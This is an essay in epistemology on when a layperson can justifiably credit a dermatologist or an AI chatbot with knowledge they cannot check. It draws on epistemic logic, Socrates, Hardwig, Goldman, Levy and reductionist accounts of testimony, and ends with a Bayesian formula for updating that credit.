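# Crediting others with knowledge when you cannot check the facts

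## Knowing that, knowing whether, and taking someone's word

People often rely on others for answers they can neither work out nor check. A patient shows a dermatologist a mole and asks whether it is malignant. The dermatologist takes a sample, looks at it under a microscope and says that it is benign. The patient cannot read the slide to check the answer, and can only form a view about the dermatologist. Users of AI systems are often in the same position. A tenant who cannot read Japanese pastes a Japanese lease into a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The chatbot answers yes and points to a clause, which the tenant cannot read.

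We can call the patient and the tenant evaluators, because each must judge whether a speaker knows the answer to a question without being able to check the answer. Philosophers disagree about when an evaluator is justified in crediting the speaker with knowledge. Some require evidence that the speaker is reliable, and others hold that a speaker deserves trust unless there is a reason for doubt. A logical difficulty underlies this disagreement. Nobody can know what is false, so it can seem that only someone who already has the answer could tell that another person knows it.

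### Knowledge, testimony and three separate acts

Philosophers call a mental state factive if a person can be in it only towards something true. Knowing is factive, but believing is not. In an example from Nagel and Wright (2017), *The Psychology of Epistemic Judgement*, guests at a dinner party can believe that you spilled the wine when your neighbour did it, but they cannot know that you did. People sometimes credit someone with knowing something that turns out to be false. When they find out, they say instead that the person only thought it was true.

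Ordinary speech has apparent exceptions to factivity. In *Knowledge by Constraint*, Holguín (2021) discusses the sentence that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria cause them. Like most philosophers, he treats this as loose talk rather than a real exception.

Knowing also takes more than being right. *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, from Cognition and Culture, gives the example of Mara, who believes by sheer luck that it is raining. Her belief is true, but it isn't knowledge because it lacks a good enough basis. Epistemologists still dispute what a good enough basis is, but whatever it is, an evaluator will not find all of it inside the speaker. Most philosophers even deny that knowledge is a mental state, partly because the truth of what a person knows usually depends on facts outside that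 person. Nagel (2011) reports this view in *Knowledge as a mental state* and argues against it.

Testimony, in the philosophical sense, is a speaker's statement offered as true, on which a hearer may rely. It covers the dermatologist's "benign" as much as anything said in court. A hearer can respond to testimony in several ways that everyday talk of "trust" runs together:

- *Crediting* the speaker with knowing the answer is a judgement about the speaker.
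- *Accepting* the answer is taking it to be true.
- *Acting* on the answer is doing what would make sense if it were true.

Crediting someone with knowledge, accepting their answer, and acting on it can each occur without the others. The patient can credit the dermatologist with knowing before the dermatologist says anything. The tenant may suspect that the chatbot is guessing and still accept its answer, because most landlords in the city write such a clause into their leases. A patient who hears "malignant" and does not believe it may still have the mole removed, because the operation is minor and missing a cancer would be serious. The tenant might also accept the chatbot's answer but hold off acting on it because a year's rent is at stake. Nagel and Wright cite evidence that people gather more information when the stakes are high and expect others to do the same. So a decision to act is,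 by itself, poor evidence that the person has credited anyone with knowledge.

### Why an ignorant evaluator cannot know that someone else knows that p

The logical difficulty can be stated exactly in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the field's founding text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interprets knowledge in terms of possible situations. A person knows something if it is true in every situation that their information leaves open. The encyclopedia's example is Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The hen there always clucks and the dog never barks. Every situation compatible with what Zoe hears includes a hen, so she knows that there is a hen. Only some of them include a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

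Let p be any statement, a the evaluator and b the speaker, and write K_b p for "b knows that p". The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that a knows that b knows that p: K_a K_b p.
2. Knowing is factive, so if b knows that p, then p is true: K_b p → p.
3. The evaluator understands this much about knowledge, and so knows the conditional in step 2: K_a (K_b p → p).
4. The evaluator can put steps 1 and 3 together and draw the conclusion. So a knows that p: K_a p.

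It follows that an evaluator who does not know that p cannot know that anyone else knows that p. As long as the patient does not know that the mole is benign, the patient cannot know that the dermatologist knows it. The dermatologist may still know it, because the argument limits only what the patient can know about the dermatologist.

The course notes *Epistemic Logic* call this principle transmissibility and list it as an axiom, although it follows from the other axioms on the list by the steps above. The principle also holds in the logic of *Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2020), which is built on quite different ideas. In that logic, to know something is to have gained access to a proof of it. If one agent has access to a proof that a second agent has access to a proof of p, the two accesses combine to give the first agent access to the proof of p as well.

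If any step is open to objection, it is step 4, which relies on closure, the assumption that people know whatever follows from what they know. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic*, on Gabriel Uzquiano's website, calls this an idealisation, since nobody knows all the consequences of everything they know. The objection is sound for long proofs, but it barely weakens the argument here, because the inference is a single step that anyone who has the idea of knowledge can take. A patient who said "she knows that it is benign, but I have no idea whether it is" would sound confused, not just slow at logic.

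The argument leaves open which piece of knowledge comes first. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) describes Ann, who e-mails Bob that they will meet for dinner on the first Sunday of August. When Bob reads the message, he simultaneously learns about the dinner and learns that Ann knows about it. The argument rules out Bob knowing that Ann knows about the dinner without knowing about it himself.

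Evaluators are also limited in what they can know about their own ignorance. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) separates ignorance whether, which is not knowing the answer to a yes-or-no question, from ignorance as unknown truth, where something is true and the person does not know it. The patient can know "I do not know whether the mole is malignant" but not "the mole is benign and I do not know it", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Likewise, the patient cannot know "the dermatologist knows that the mole is benign, and I do not", although a nurse who has read the file can know that the dermatologist knows this and the patient does not.

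### Knowing whether

Evaluators recognise that other people know things they themselves do not, but they express this with "knows where", "knows who" or "knows whether" rather than "knows that". Each of these phrases introduces a question inside the sentence. Drawing on the linguist Lauri Karttunen's 1977 work, Nagel and Wright explain that the person knows the true answer to the embedded question, whatever that answer may be. In their example, a tall man can see over a wall, and someone too short to see over it can say that he knows what is on the far side. The man knows that a goat is there, while the person crediting him with knowledge does not.

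For yes-or-no questions, b knows whether p if b knows that p or knows that not-p (in symbols, K_b p or K_b not-p). Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, states that one person can know whether another knows whether p without knowing whether p themselves.

A small model by van Ditmarsch and colleagues shows how this is possible. Alice is to interview Bob in a coffeehouse at noon, and the traffic is unpredictable. Ten minutes before noon, each knows whether they themselves will be on time, but not whether the other will. Bob is the evaluator, and the question is whether Alice will be on time. Bob cannot tell which of two situations, labeled w and s, he is in, but Alice can.

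| Statement | Situation w | Situation s |
|---|---|---|
| Alice will be on time | true | false |
| Alice knows that she will be on time | true | false |
| Alice knows that she will be late | false | true |
| Alice knows whether she will be on time | true | true |

Bob knows a statement only if it is true in both columns. Only the statement in the last row is true in both, so Bob knows that Alice knows whether she will be on time. He does not know that she will be on time and, as the four-step argument implies, he does not know that she knows it.

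The difference is that the "or" falls within what Bob knows. He knows that either Alice knows she will be on time or Alice knows she will be late, but he doesn't know which. This requires that someone can know an "either-or" statement without knowing which half is true. The access-based logic described above rules that out, because its agents know "A or B" only if they know A or know B. Under that rule, Bob would have to know that Alice knows she will be on time, or know that she knows she will be late, and by transmissibility he would then know the answer himself. So on the strictest conception, where all knowledge is access to a proof, evaluators cannot know that an expert knows the answer without knowing it themselves. Bob has no proof of either half, but he does have good grounds for the whole statement, and evaluators are normally in the same position with experts.

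Those grounds concern Alice's position. Bob knows where she is and what she can work out from there, much as the person at the wall knows that the man is tall. *Knowing Whether (2013)* has a similar case in which one agent calls another who has a secret, and after the call both know whether the secret is p. A third person who knows that the secret came up in the call can credit both agents with knowing whether it is p, without knowing the answer.

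Crediting someone with knowing whether a mole is malignant does not commit the evaluator to either answer, because knowing whether it is malignant is the same as knowing whether it is not. Nor can the evaluator simply infer credit on one question from credit on others. Wang points out that someone can know whether "if A then B" is true, and know whether A, without knowing whether B. A dermatologist may know that a malignant mole would have to come out, and know that this mole is not malignant, and still not know whether it has to come out, since there may be another reason to remove it. An evaluator therefore has to give credit question by question, or find a reason for giving it across a whole field.

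Wang reports that across languages, the verb for believing does not take embedded questions. In English, for example, nobody "believes whether" a mole is malignant. The closest equivalent is being opinionated, which means believing one answer or the other. It is easy to observe that a speaker is opinionated, since the speaker only has to answer firmly. But an opinionated speaker may be wrong, and knowing whether p requires having the right answer.

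In Bob's model, Alice is never unsure of her own arrival, so Bob has nothing to rule out before crediting her with knowledge. An evaluator usually has to find out whether the other party knows. In a second version of the story, Bob is running late and leaves a message asking Alice's friend Carol to tell her. He cannot tell whether Carol passed it on. Two of the situations he must consider possible have the same arrival times and differ only in whether Alice knows that he will be late, so he cannot credit her with knowing. The patient and the tenant are closer to Bob's position in this second version. Dermatologists misread slides and chatbots misread leases, so an evaluator needs some reason to rule out a misreading in the case at hand before giving credit.

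### What changes when the speaker answers

Suppose the evaluator has such a ground, and the speaker, b, then says that p. If b knows whether p and is sincere, then p is true. Either b knows that p or b knows that not-p. A sincere speaker says only what they take to be true, so b would not have said p while knowing that not-p. So b knows that p, and p is true because knowing is factive. An evaluator who knows that b knows whether p, and that b is sincere, can follow the same steps on hearing b say p and come to know p without checking it, as the patient does without looking at the slide.

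Both premises are necessary. A speaker who lacks knowledge offers only an opinion, and one who lacks sincerity may mislead the hearer despite knowing the truth, as a dermatologist might to sell an operation. Philosophers dispute whether a hearer must actually reason this way to learn from testimony, but the argument does show what must be true of the speaker for the answer to be safe to accept.

The patient can say "she knows whether it is malignant" without taking a view on the mole. But once she answers that it is benign, a patient who still credits her with knowing, and believes she is sincere, is committed to its being benign. The evaluator's grounds for the credit must therefore be in place before the answer comes, or at least must not depend on the answer's being right. A tenant might reason that the chatbot says the landlord may keep the deposit, so the landlord may keep it, so the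 chatbot was right, so it evidently understands leases. This reasoning is circular and gives the tenant no more reason to trust the chatbot than he had at the start.

A patient can have good reason to think that a dermatologist knows whether a mole is malignant, and lose that reason on hearing the verdict. Suppose that 1 in 100 moles like the patient's is malignant, that 90% of dermatologists can tell which, and that the other 10% toss a coin. All of them are sincere, in that even those who toss a coin believe the result. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 have a malignant mole. The dermatologists who can tell see 9,000 of the patients and call 90 moles malignant, all correctly. The coin-tossers see 1,000 patients and call about 500 moles malignant, of which about 5 are. So there are about 590 verdicts of "malignant", and only 90 of them, about 15%, come from a dermatologist who knows. A patient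 who was 90% confident before the verdict that the dermatologist could tell should now be about 15% confident. After a verdict of "benign", that confidence should rise to about 95%.

The patient in this example cannot read a slide but believes that most moles are harmless, so an unlikely answer lowers the credit the patient gives the speaker. If half of such moles were malignant, either verdict would leave that credit at 90%. The less evaluators know about the subject, the less they can learn about the speaker from the answer itself.

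### Justified credit, true credit and lucky answers

An evaluator can be justified in crediting a speaker with knowledge the speaker lacks, because the justification depends on the evaluator's reasons, while the truth of the credit depends on the speaker and the facts. Suppose a patient knows that the dermatologist is highly qualified and has hardly ever been wrong. That morning, a technician swapped two patients' slides. The patient is justified in crediting the dermatologist with knowing whether the mole is malignant, but the dermatologist doesn't know, because the slide shows someone else's skin. Nagel and Wright report that laypeople agree with philosophers that a careful judgement based on misleading evidence can be justified and false. The same is true of judgements about what someone knows. A credit can also be true but unjustified, as when a patient trusts a dermatologist because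 of his expensive watch and the dermatologist does know.

The swapped slides also show how a speaker can be right without knowing. If both moles happen to be benign, the dermatologist's "benign" is well reasoned but true only by luck. A later test that confirmed the answer would not reveal the swap.

A speaker's confidence is not a safe guide either. Nagel and Wright retell the philosopher Colin Radford's example of a history student who very hesitantly gives the date of Elizabeth I's death as 1603 and thinks he is only guessing. He gets enough answers right that Radford thought he was remembering, and therefore knew. Many philosophers disagreed, but if Radford is right, an evaluator who relies on confidence will fail to credit some people who know.

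Holguín raises a harder case against the idea that luck excludes knowledge. Peggy and Pete have each bought and memorised an answer sheet from Roger, a corrupt teaching assistant. Just before the exam, Roger tells them that one sheet is for the wrong exam, that he does not know which, and that the two sheets disagree on every question. Peggy's sheet has 1989 for the fall of the Berlin Wall and Pete's has 1991. If Peggy says "one of us knows what the answer to this question is", that sounds true. Once the good sheet turns out to be hers, it also sounds true to say that Peggy knew. Yet she was aware that she had no more than an even chance of being right. With 1,000 students and 1,000 different sheets, her chance falls to one in a thousand, and both statements sound just as true.

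Holguín uses cases outside exams, such as two colleagues whose boss told one of them the wrong room for a meeting, to answer the possible objection that in an exam "knows" just means "can give the right answer". He also doesn't think the puzzle comes from the difference between "knows what" and "knows that", because "Peggy knows what the answer is but does not know that it is 1989" sounds like a contradiction. He concludes that the meaning of "know" shifts with context, and that in some contexts knowing requires very little.

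If he is right, "one of these speakers knows" can be true in a sense that requires only that one of them has the correct answer. That sense is too weak for the patient and the tenant. Peggy would not bet on 1989 at worse than even odds, and in one version of the story she sells her answers to a third student, Ken, who does not know that anything is wrong with the sheets. Ken also gets the right answer, but from someone who could not have told him whether to rely on it.

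## The doubt that only an expert can recognise an expert

A patient needs some reason to believe that a dermatologist has read a slide correctly before crediting them with knowing whether a mole is malignant. A sceptic will doubt that someone who knows no medicine could have such a reason. Good and bad dermatologists differ in what they say and do about skin, which the patient cannot judge. If the doubt is sound, only people with medical knowledge can be justified in crediting a doctor with it.

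### Socrates on doctors and pretenders

Plato set out the doubt in the *Charmides*, a dialogue in which Socrates and Critias try to define temperance. Critias proposes that temperance is a knowledge whose subject is knowledge itself. Socrates grants that this would be a great benefit if it showed people who knows what. They would leave each task to someone who knew how to do it, and nobody could pass for a doctor, a navigator or a general without being one. But he argues, at about 170a to 171c, that knowledge of knowledge cannot give anyone this power:

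1. Someone who has knowledge of knowledge, and nothing else, can tell that one thing is knowledge and another is not.
2. People know what is healthy through medicine, what is harmonious through music and how to build through the builder's art. They do not know these things through knowledge of knowledge.
3. So a person who has knowledge of knowledge but no medicine may see that a man knows something, but not that what he knows is medicine.
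4. So this person cannot tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

Socrates then starts again from the way anyone would go about testing a doctor:

1. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, which is health and disease.
2. So anyone who wants to find out whether a man has medical knowledge must examine him on health and disease.
3. To examine him on these is to ask whether what he says is true and whether what he does is correct.
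4. Only someone with medical knowledge can answer either question.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and the same holds for every other kind of expert.

The argument from testing applies to anyone who has to choose a doctor, while the argument from knowledge of knowledge matters mainly to people who accept Critias's definition of temperance. The argument from testing also goes further than the four-step argument from epistemic logic, which still let the patient credit the dermatologist with knowing *whether* the mole is malignant. If Socrates is right, the patient has no grounds even for that. Bob had grounds for crediting Alice, but everyone understands how travellers can tell that they are running late, while few people outside medicine understand how a slide shows that a mole is malignant.

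A critic can challenge two claims in the argument from testing. The first is that a doctor's statements and actions about health are the only things to examine. The second is that only a doctor can judge them.

### Hardwig on blind trust

The modern layperson is often in an even worse position than Socrates supposed. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes someone who has not done the research behind an expert's answer, is not competent to do it, cannot judge the quality of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand that evidence. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He believes relativity physics, but after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspects he could never obtain the evidence for it.

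Hardwig concludes that someone who cannot check the facts also cannot determine who the experts are. Asking the right questions may expose only a few obvious quacks. A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. Socrates reached nearly the same conclusion. The patient can ask other physicians about the doctor, but then has to rely on them.

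Hardwig thinks laypeople should still believe experts. In any complex culture, people know far more between them than one person could check. If beliefs taken from experts were irrational, a culture's members would become less rational as the culture learned more, which he finds paradoxical. Laypeople who insist on making up their own minds will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He adds that even someone who mistakenly picks the lesser of two experts does better than they would by relying on their own opinion. This is some comfort to a patient, but only if the person they picked is a real doctor.

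It is harder to say whether the layperson gains knowledge as well as rational belief. Hardwig asks whether a person can come to know p by knowing that an expert knows it, without having any of the evidence. His main example is a particle physics experiment whose report lists 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then made measurements on 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind it wanted. Hardwig says that many of the people named on such a report do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. So either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the group knows the result.

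In 1985 Hardwig left that choice to his readers. In his 1991 paper *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, he cautiously accepted that individuals can know in this way, as Moretti notes in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. There he also called the trust involved blind, or "at least partially blind", in a passage that Goldman (2001) highlights in *Experts*. The trust is blind in that the hearer believes the answer without seeing the evidence for it.

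Hardwig also makes the stronger claim that the layperson's reasons are evidence only that the expert knows what they are talking about, not evidence for p. Moretti uses probability theory to argue against this. Suppose that hearing an expert assert p makes a layperson more confident that the expert has good evidence for p, and that learning of such evidence would make the layperson more confident of p. The assertion still might not raise the probability of p, because A can support B, and B support C, without A supporting C. A theorem shows that the assertion does raise it if one more condition holds. Once the layperson knows whether the expert has good evidence, the assertion must not lower the probability of p. This condition normally holds in the natural sciences. Moretti sets the social sciences aside, because an economist who predicts a crash may help to cause it.

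So the patient's grounds for trusting the dermatologist are normally also evidence about the mole. But this result doesn't answer Socrates' doubt, because it assumes that the layperson already treats a statement made in the role of an expert as a sign of good evidence, and a pretender speaks in that role too.

### What an outsider can check, and when

Goldman rejects the claim that only an expert can judge whether another expert is right. His novice is someone who has no opinions of their own in the field that they can rely on. A statement is esoteric for the novice if it belongs to the field and the novice cannot assess its truth. It is exoteric if the novice can assess it, now or later. The novice may not understand an esoteric statement, or may understand it but have no way to check it, as with "the mole is benign".

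The same statement can be esoteric for a person at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep turning out true, novices can infer that this person has a way of knowing that novices lack. Similarly, a driver who has no idea what will fix the car can still see that it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. Luck is an especially poor explanation for success when there are very many possible answers, as there were when engineers had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

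In some fields, then, Socrates is wrong that only an expert can judge an expert's work, because the expert's statements do not stay esoteric. People who cannot follow an engineer's calculations can see whether the bridge stands or falls. Even divination, which Socrates lists among the arts that need protection from charlatans, is easy to test, because anyone can eventually see whether the prediction came true. But philosophers' claims about whether numbers exist stay esoteric. No future event will show an outsider which philosopher was right, so only other philosophers can examine those who claim to know.

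An outsider can often check one part of an expert's work but not another. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing, as Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. If a dermatologist calls a mole malignant and removes it, and the patient stays well, the patient cannot tell whether the operation prevented a cancer or there was none to prevent. Levy also observes that anyone can see when ChatGPT breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. The tenant with the Japanese lease could notice such a breakdown, but he could not tell a fluent misreading of a clause from a correct reading.

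Sometimes even experts cannot agree on who was right. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another of more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Yet other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. This conflict remains unresolved even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, so novices have little hope of working out whether economists or epidemiologists were right about the overall effects of COVID lockdowns. Levy thinks this is typical of lasting disputes, because when outsiders can easily check which side was right, they have usually done so already and the dispute has ended.

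### Having reasons without having the expert's reasons

Socrates also assumed that to test a doctor one must examine the doctor on health and disease. Goldman denies this. He agrees with Hardwig that a novice usually lacks R, the expert's reasons for believing p. The novice does not know all the premises, cannot judge how well they support p, and is unaware of many possible defeaters (evidence that would remove or weaken the justification). But the novice may have other reasons, R*, for believing that the expert has good reasons for p.

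The dermatologist's R might include the shape of the cells on the slide. The patient's R* might include nothing about cells, only that a good hospital employs the dermatologist and that other doctors send her their difficult cases. Goldman looks for R* in the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

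Goldman complains that Hardwig gives this possibility too little attention. That is a little unfair, since Hardwig's own formula for rational trust requires the layperson to have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig even says that the layperson's reasons are easy to come by, because the layperson can have good grounds for thinking that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. But a few pages later he says that the layperson cannot determine who really is an expert. It is hard to see how both claims can be true, and Goldman's distinction between the layperson's reasons (R*) and the expert's (R) makes the conflict clear. Everyone in this debate can accept that R* differs from R, but they disagree about how much of R* a person can get without knowing the field.

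Suppose two experts debate in front of a novice. One rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a rebuttal. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably explain the difference by supposing that the first expert knows more. He calls this inference a delicate matter, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

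Courts face this problem when scientists contradict each other in front of judges and jurors who have no scientific training. Scott Brewer discussed this situation in a 1998 article, *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*. As Goldman reports, Brewer warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a high price for it, as they do in adversarial trials. If lawyers choose their witnesses partly for a convincing manner, jurors learn little from it. Jurors also cannot leave the courtroom to look into a witness's past record.

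### Levy's case for abandoning the problem

Levy thinks that Goldman has picked out the right kinds of evidence, but that in lasting disputes only an expert could use them properly. Agreement among a hundred scientists, for example, adds weight to an opinion only if they have not simply copied it from one another. People who deny that humans are warming the climate often accept that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how far climate scientists *should* rely on each other. All scientists depend on colleagues for data and for whole theories, and the right amount of dependence probably differs between, say, glaciologists and computational linguists. Credentials are no easier to use, because both sides can usually produce impressive ones. Frederick Seitz, who supported the climate doubters, had been president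 of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Levy compares novices who try to settle such matters with experts who commit what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, which means settling a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence themselves. An expert on the evolution of viruses would be trespassing if they decided in this way whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Many philosophers hold that learning that a judgement came from trespassing undermines the justification for believing it. A novice who decides which climate scientists are properly independent has even less training than the trespasser, so Levy concludes that the novice's judgement is at least as suspect.

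Levy argues that people use Goldman's kinds of evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, comes to trust its professors. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the New York Times both respond sensibly when a caption or an introduction gives an expert's position and institution. When one group ends up with worse beliefs, Levy says, it is usually because they started out trusting worse sources, and more careful checking would not have helped. He does not call ordinary trust groundless, and he accepts that people who trust well gain knowledge.

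Levy therefore recommends that philosophers stop looking for a method that novices could use and work instead on the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen among others, he calls the present environment hostile because many people profit from exploiting the weaknesses of human thinking. He takes the history of commerce as his model. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller's reputation, and governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways of assuring quality and credit. He wants similar assurances for knowledge, with reliable news sources reaching more people, experts being more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorsing well-tested claims. He admits that this could give governments and companies too much power.

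The comparison with trespassing proves less than Levy needs. Trespassers are less reliable than the experts whose field they enter, but a novice choosing between two experts benefits from doing any better than a coin toss. Levy allows in a footnote that choosing between rival answers may take less expertise than working one out. His remedy also brings back the difficulty it was meant to avoid, because whoever decides which news sources deserve a wider reach must recognise experts in many fields and will be a novice in most of them.

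### What the sceptic can still maintain

The sceptic cannot defend the claim that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, because non-experts can check some medical statements once patients recover or die. But Hardwig's problem may still have no general solution. Grygieńć (2021) concludes that it has no convincing one, and that the only hope is to find ways around it. Levy's proposal is one such way.

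The doubt is strongest in fields where outsiders never become able to check any statement for themselves. Goldman argues that once novices have confirmed a few experts by their visible successes, they can also credit the people those experts train or recommend. That works for engineers because the chain of recommendations leads back to people whose bridges stood. In a field without such successes, the chain leads only to other members of the field. They may train, examine and rank one another as strictly as engineers do, so an outsider who looks only at diplomas will see no difference.

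A sceptic can also point to disputes in which each side has its own credentials, allies and apparent successes. A novice may then have some R* for both experts and no way to weigh one against the other. Hardwig accepts that laypeople who cannot rank the experts must suspend belief or, if they have to believe something, form a belief on a non-rational basis. A patient whose two dermatologists disagree may have to decide about the operation without being justified in crediting either with knowing whether the mole is malignant.

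## The view that credit needs evidence about the speaker

A patient can have evidence about a dermatologist without knowing any dermatology. Reductionists think that the patient needs such evidence before accepting the dermatologist's verdict. They hold that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. On their account, a patient who hears "benign" perceives that the dermatologist said it, remembers how often such statements have been true, and infers that this one is probably true.

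### From Hume to Fricker

Reductionism goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century, and Elizabeth Fricker is among its recent defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the view by two conditions, both of which a hearer must meet to be justified in believing what a speaker says:

1. The hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony themselves.
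2. The hearer has no unanswered evidence that the statement is false or unlikely.

Opponents of reductionism accept something like condition 2, so the dispute is about condition 1. Reductionists insist on condition 1 mainly because they worry about gullibility. They argue that without it, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger's post simply because the reader knew of nothing that counted against it.

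Global reductionists think the hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer can then reason that most of what people say is true, so the friend probably has a puppy. Fricker objects that testimony varies too much in reliability for this. People are very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics, so an average over all topics is a poor guide to any one of them. A patient who relied on the average would have as much reason to believe a fortune-teller as a dermatologist.

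Local reductionists ask instead for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. For example, the friend may have announced new pets before, and the hearer may have visited each time and seen the animal. This version suits the evaluator's problem better, because knowing one thing doesn't guarantee knowing another. Even if the tenant has found that his chatbot is right about train times, he still needs reasons to trust it about Japanese leases.

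Local reductionism is also very demanding. Most of what a patient knows about a dermatologist comes from others, such as the university that issued her diploma and the hospital that lists her on its website. Under Condition 1, the patient can use these sources only if the reasons for trusting them lead back to something the patient has observed. For example, the same hospital may once have set the patient's broken arm, and the arm healed, but that observation has little to do with how well the dermatologist reads slides.

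### Competence and sincerity

The positive reasons reductionists ask for must cover both the speaker's competence and sincerity, since an answer is safe to accept only if the speaker has both.

Goldman gives two examples about a speaker's competence. In one, a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child. In the other, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The examples show two ways to lack competence, since the child doesn't have the ability to know and the blindfolded speaker doesn't have the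 opportunity. Jurors can assess an eyewitness's ability and opportunity by asking how good the witness's eyesight is and whether they were really at the scene.

Evidence that a speaker is competent is not evidence that she is sincere. For example, a diploma may show that a dermatologist can read a slide, but it gives no reason to think she will report what she sees.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

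Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rival experts:

- *Arguments*: how each expert defends their own view and criticises the other's.
- *Agreement*: how many other experts take each side.
- *Appraisals and credentials*: how other experts rate the two, including through degrees, accreditations and work experience.
- *Interests and biases*: what might distort each expert's judgement or give them a reason to lie.
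- *Track records*: how often each has been right before, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence.

He does not commit to reductionism. He argues that evidence about a speaker can strengthen or destroy a hearer's justification, whether or not hearers always need such evidence to begin with. But a reductionist can use the same list to explain where a novice's positive reasons could come from.

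Credentials are the easiest of these to look up. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement because he assumes that examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore weak evidence of expertise if the examiners know little. He cites a 1994 critique of the mental health profession by Robyn Dawes, who found the practitioners' expertise very doubtful even though the profession values credentials highly.

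Even examiners who know their subject may test the wrong thing. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. In dermatology, a primary question might be which features of a mole indicate cancer. A candidate who could recite every study on the subject might still be wrong about which features matter. Goldman allows that such a person is an expert in a weak sense, but a patient needs someone who can answer the primary question correctly.

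A credential helps the patient only if people who know are more likely to hold it than people who do not. Suppose that 90% of the dermatologists who can read slides have a certificate, and that 10% of those who cannot read slides also have it. Learning that a dermatologist has the certificate should then multiply the patient's odds that the dermatologist can read slides by nine. If the exam did not test slide-reading, the two groups might hold the certificate equally often, and the patient could not learn from it whether a dermatologist can read slides.

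### Experts with reasons to mislead

If two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to believe the other. Goldman agrees, provided the novice has nothing else to go on. He adds that interests can also distort the opinions of sincere people. For example, someone whom lawyers regularly hire to testify for the defence has a reputation to keep up, and so an economic interest in giving strong testimony at the next trial.

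Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as evidence that interests matter. They compared published reports on new cancer drugs by sponsor. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A novice who knew these figures would be right to be wary of company-sponsored research, but it is hard to say how wary. Suppose that both groups tested equally good drugs and that the non-profit studies were all correct. Then about 38 of every 100 company-sponsored studies should have been unfavourable, but only 5 were. So 33 of the other 95, or about a third, were too favourable to the drug. But companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, in which case some of the gap is not due to bias. The novice would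 need to know how companies choose their studies, which is much harder to find out than who paid.

The novice can also do little with this evidence when both experts have something to gain, as Goldman says often happens. A bias that affects a whole field is worse still, because a patient who asks for a second opinion may get one with the same bias. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. Goldman also discusses feminist epistemologists' concern that researchers in a field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some relevant evidence, or to see why it matters.

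### How an answer changes the credit

Credentials and interests give an evaluator some initial confidence in a speaker. The speaker's answer can then raise or lower it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Owen and Sobel (both in 1987) and Goldman (in 1999) used Bayesian analysis to explain how hearers can acquire positive reasons for accepting testimony. Bayesian analysis works out how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. A simple version of it needs three numbers:

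- k is the chance, before the speaker answers, that the speaker knows whether p.
- π is the chance, before the answer, that p is true.
- s is the chance that a speaker who does not know will say p.

Assume that speakers who know are sincere, that they are no more common when p is true than when it is false, and that speakers who do not know say p equally often in both cases. A speaker who knows will say p exactly when p is true, so the chance of meeting a speaker who knows and says p is k × π. The chance of meeting one who does not know and says p is (1 − k) × s. The credit that the speaker deserves after saying p is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

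P(knows | says p) = kπ / (kπ + (1 − k)s)

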